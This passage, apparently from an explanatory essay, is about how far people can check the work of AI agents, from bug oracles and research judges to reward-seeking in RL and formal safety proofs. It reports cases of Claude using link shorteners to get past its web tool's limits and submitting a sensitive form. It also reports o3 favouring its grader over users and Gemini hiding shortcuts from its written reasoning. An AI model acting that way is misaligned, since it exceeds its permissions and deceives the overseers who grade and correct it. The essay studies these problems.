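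This evaluator suits a long search. It misses any bug that the agent doesn't trigger, but it almost never accepts a false one if the tester runs an unmodified copy of the program. But it doesn't measure how serious a crash is. Claude removed duplicates and ranked the crashes, and then security researchers validated each vulnerability.

Logic errors give no such signal. If a shop's website lets a customer use the same voucher twice, the program keeps running normally while the shop loses money. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work. It compares four ways of using language models to find such bugs, both past and new, and the simplest methods worked best. Developers have already settled that the behaviour in the past bugs was wrong, but somebody still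 has to decide whether a new finding is a bug, and often the only person who knows the rule forgot to write it down.

An agent can propose the missing rules itself. In January 2026 Anthropic described one that infers properties a piece of Python code should satisfy and then tests them on many generated inputs. The write-up's example is a sorting test that checks only whether the output is in order, so an empty list passes. Such a test would be a poor reward for an optimisation loop, but it is still useful for finding bugs, because a failure is worth investigating and people validated what the agent found.

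### Automated research

Agents have become good at improving the score in research that has one. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) reports that AI agents at Anthropic reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

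This is a strong result for a loop whose evaluator has to rely on proxies. A sycophancy score comes from a limited set of conversations, and a model could improve it by disagreeing with everyone. Scoring the finished model on conversations the agents never saw would expose overfitting, but a model that always disagrees might score well on those too. A test in which the user is right would catch this. Researchers can add such tests for failures they understand well, and the paper's title limits its claim to those.

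Much of research is choosing what to work on, and there is no score to start from when making that choice. In *TASTE*, also from August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton gave language models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with expert labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored close to chance, and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

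With 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%. The best model's score was at the edge of that range, so it could be luck, especially since it was the highest of several. The November results could also be partly luck, but they give no sign that models' judgement of research is improving along with their mathematics and programming.

Suppose such a judge filters proposals in a loop, where one proposal in ten is good, and it passes 60% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, it passes 60 good and 360 bad, which raises the share of good proposals from 10% to only 14%. A judge that passed 77% of the good and 23% of the bad would raise it to 27%. Neither judge could run a long search unsupervised. The human figure is well short of 100%, so experts evidently disagree about which proposals are good, and even a judge that matched their labels perfectly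 would not be an exact check.

### Paid freelance work

People have to judge most paid work by looking at it. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

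So models can get much better at work that no program can check, but without an exact evaluator it is harder to let an agent work unsupervised. A person who needs ten minutes to compare two designs can make about 50 comparisons in a working day, while FunSearch's evaluator ran about a million programs. A longer search has to replace the person with a model that predicts the person's verdict. Gao and colleagues' experiments used reward models of this kind, and too much optimisation against them made the answers worse.

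Some of the other protections carry over. A client writes the brief before the agent starts, and the agent hands over finished work for someone else to inspect. But the inspector can be impressed by appearances. A building plan can look professional but have a staircase that is too steep, and the client may not find out until the builder does.

### What can anyone check about a faster service?

Most agent tasks are a mixture. Suppose a web shop has a service that looks up prices in 80 milliseconds, and the owner asks an agent to make it faster. The agent adds a cache, which remembers each price for an hour. If the cache answers 90% of requests in 5 milliseconds and the rest take 85, the average time falls to

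0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 85 = 13 milliseconds.

The evaluator replays a million recorded requests on a copy of the database and compares the new answers with the old ones. They all match, because nobody is changing prices in the copy. In the real shop, customers may now see prices that are an hour out of date, even though the speedup is real, the test code has no bug, and the agent need not have tried to cheat.

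| What the owner wants | Best available check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The discount formula gives the same results | Exact, by proving that the old and new code agree on every input | An error in the old formula |
| The agent changed only the permitted files | Exact, by comparing the files | Harm done through permitted files |
| Customers get the same answers | Sampled, by replaying requests | Rare requests and changing prices |
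| The service is faster | Sampled, by timing it under test traffic | Delays on the busiest day |
| Old prices are acceptable to customers | None beforehand; the owner has to decide | Complaints that come later |
| Engineers can maintain the new code | None beforehand; a colleague can give an opinion | Problems in next year's changes |

If a sampled check of a million requests finds no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than about three in a million, by the same arithmetic as for random software tests. If the shop handles 100 million requests a day, it could still give up to about 300 wrong answers a day. This bound also assumes that future requests resemble the recorded ones.

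The agent may share its environment with the evaluator too. On the live server, it could change the clock, the log files or the alarm settings. The owner can prevent this by accepting only a code change and testing it on a separate machine, as comparator does with proofs. But this makes the test less realistic, because the separate machine won't show whether the cache uses up memory that another service on the live server needs.

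Effects outside the task are even harder to score. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) lists cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data, or used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact. An evaluator that checks only the final answer would give such a run full marks. Nobody can list every harmful action in advance, so it is more practical to withhold permissions the agent doesn't need.

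The owner can also release the new service to 1% of customers and restore the old one if anything looks wrong. Doubt then counts against the change, as it did for AlphaEvolve's sofas. This works for damage that appears quickly and that someone can undo, but a broken backup may go unnoticed until somebody needs it.

A narrower task would avoid some of these problems. The owner could let the agent add only database indexes, which affect how fast the database finds a price but not which price it returns. Google's engineers protected AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule in the same way. The shop would probably get a smaller speedup, but the new indexes wouldn't cause any customer to see an old price.

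### Does training on checkable tasks teach models to please the grader?

AI companies train their models on many tasks with automatic graders. A model might learn from this to work out what a grader rewards, and then do the same on tasks where the grader is much easier to game.

In July 2026 Højmark and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it did. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. This is direct evidence that training can strengthen the tendency, but it comes from one run and used beliefs the researchers had planted. We can infer little from it about how much safety training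 would reduce the tendency.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) offers a reason. Its mathematical framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. Suppose there is enough computing for 10,000 training steps. If all the steps use one environment, a trick that works only there can earn rewards on every step. If they are spread evenly over 1,000 environments, the trick can earn rewards on only about ten steps, while the strategy of finding out what the grader rewards can still work on all 10,000.

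Doing the task honestly is also a general strategy. If every grader were sound, a model aiming for reward and a model aiming to solve the problem would both have to solve it to earn the reward, so training would favor neither. A sound evaluator stops false answers from earning rewards, but it can't show why a model gives true ones. The difference would appear only later, for example when the trained model writes a report for a client with little time to check it.

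Trying to train a model out of taking shortcuts can hide the habit. In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* described a training run that accidentally penalised a model for shortcuts mentioned in its written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, which would have looked like an improvement to an engineer reading only the reasoning, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

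There is also evidence that this problem doesn't have to become severe. Google reports that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. In Zhang's experiment, training on leaky tests didn't make false accepts more common, but the models were small, so the o3 result is the better guide to large systems. Training on checkable tasks seems likely to make some models more inclined to please graders, but nobody has shown how strongly this carries over to ordinary work.

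### Could a proof cover an AI's effects on the world?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proof beyond software. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the AI meets the specification in that model. When certainty is out of reach, the proof may instead establish a limit on the probability of harm. Joar Skalse, whose theorem shows how rare safe proxy rewards are, co-wrote the paper.

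The case for this is similar to the case for Lean. People don't have to trust or understand the AI if they can check a proof about what it will do. AI can help write the model, the specification and the proof, so expert labour may be less of an obstacle than it used to be. The system can also refuse to take any action it can't prove safe, so doubt again counts against the candidate action.

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, also from 2024, that a proof applies to a model of the world, not to the world itself. He argued that nobody has a model or measurements nearly accurate enough for a strong guarantee about something like the effect of a new molecule on the human body.

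A short calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose the proof limits the chance of harm to ε whenever the world model is adequate, and let δ be the chance that the model leaves out something important. Then

chance of harm ≤ ε + δ.

If ε is one in a million and δ is 1%, the guarantee is about 1%. A better proof can reduce ε further but won't change δ. Dalrymple and colleagues would reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, for instance by covering a range of possible behaviours. That reduces δ if the range is wide enough, but if it is too wide, the proof may fail for every useful action.

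Progress since 2024 has been much faster on proofs than on world models. The 123 verified libraries and the Miden proofs would have looked very ambitious when the paper came out. But these proofs are about computers, whose instructions people defined. Even for software, language models' descriptions of existing systems such as Etcd matched the real code only about half the time. A description of a city or an economy has no source code to check it against.

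Formal proof looks most promising for the boundary around an agent. Engineers can prove that a sandbox blocks network access, or that a payment program never sends more than a fixed amount, without modelling human behaviour, but they still have to choose the right rule. When Claude used link-shortening services to get around its web tool's limits, the tool may well have been enforcing its rule correctly, in which case proving that it did so would not have stopped Claude from reaching the page.
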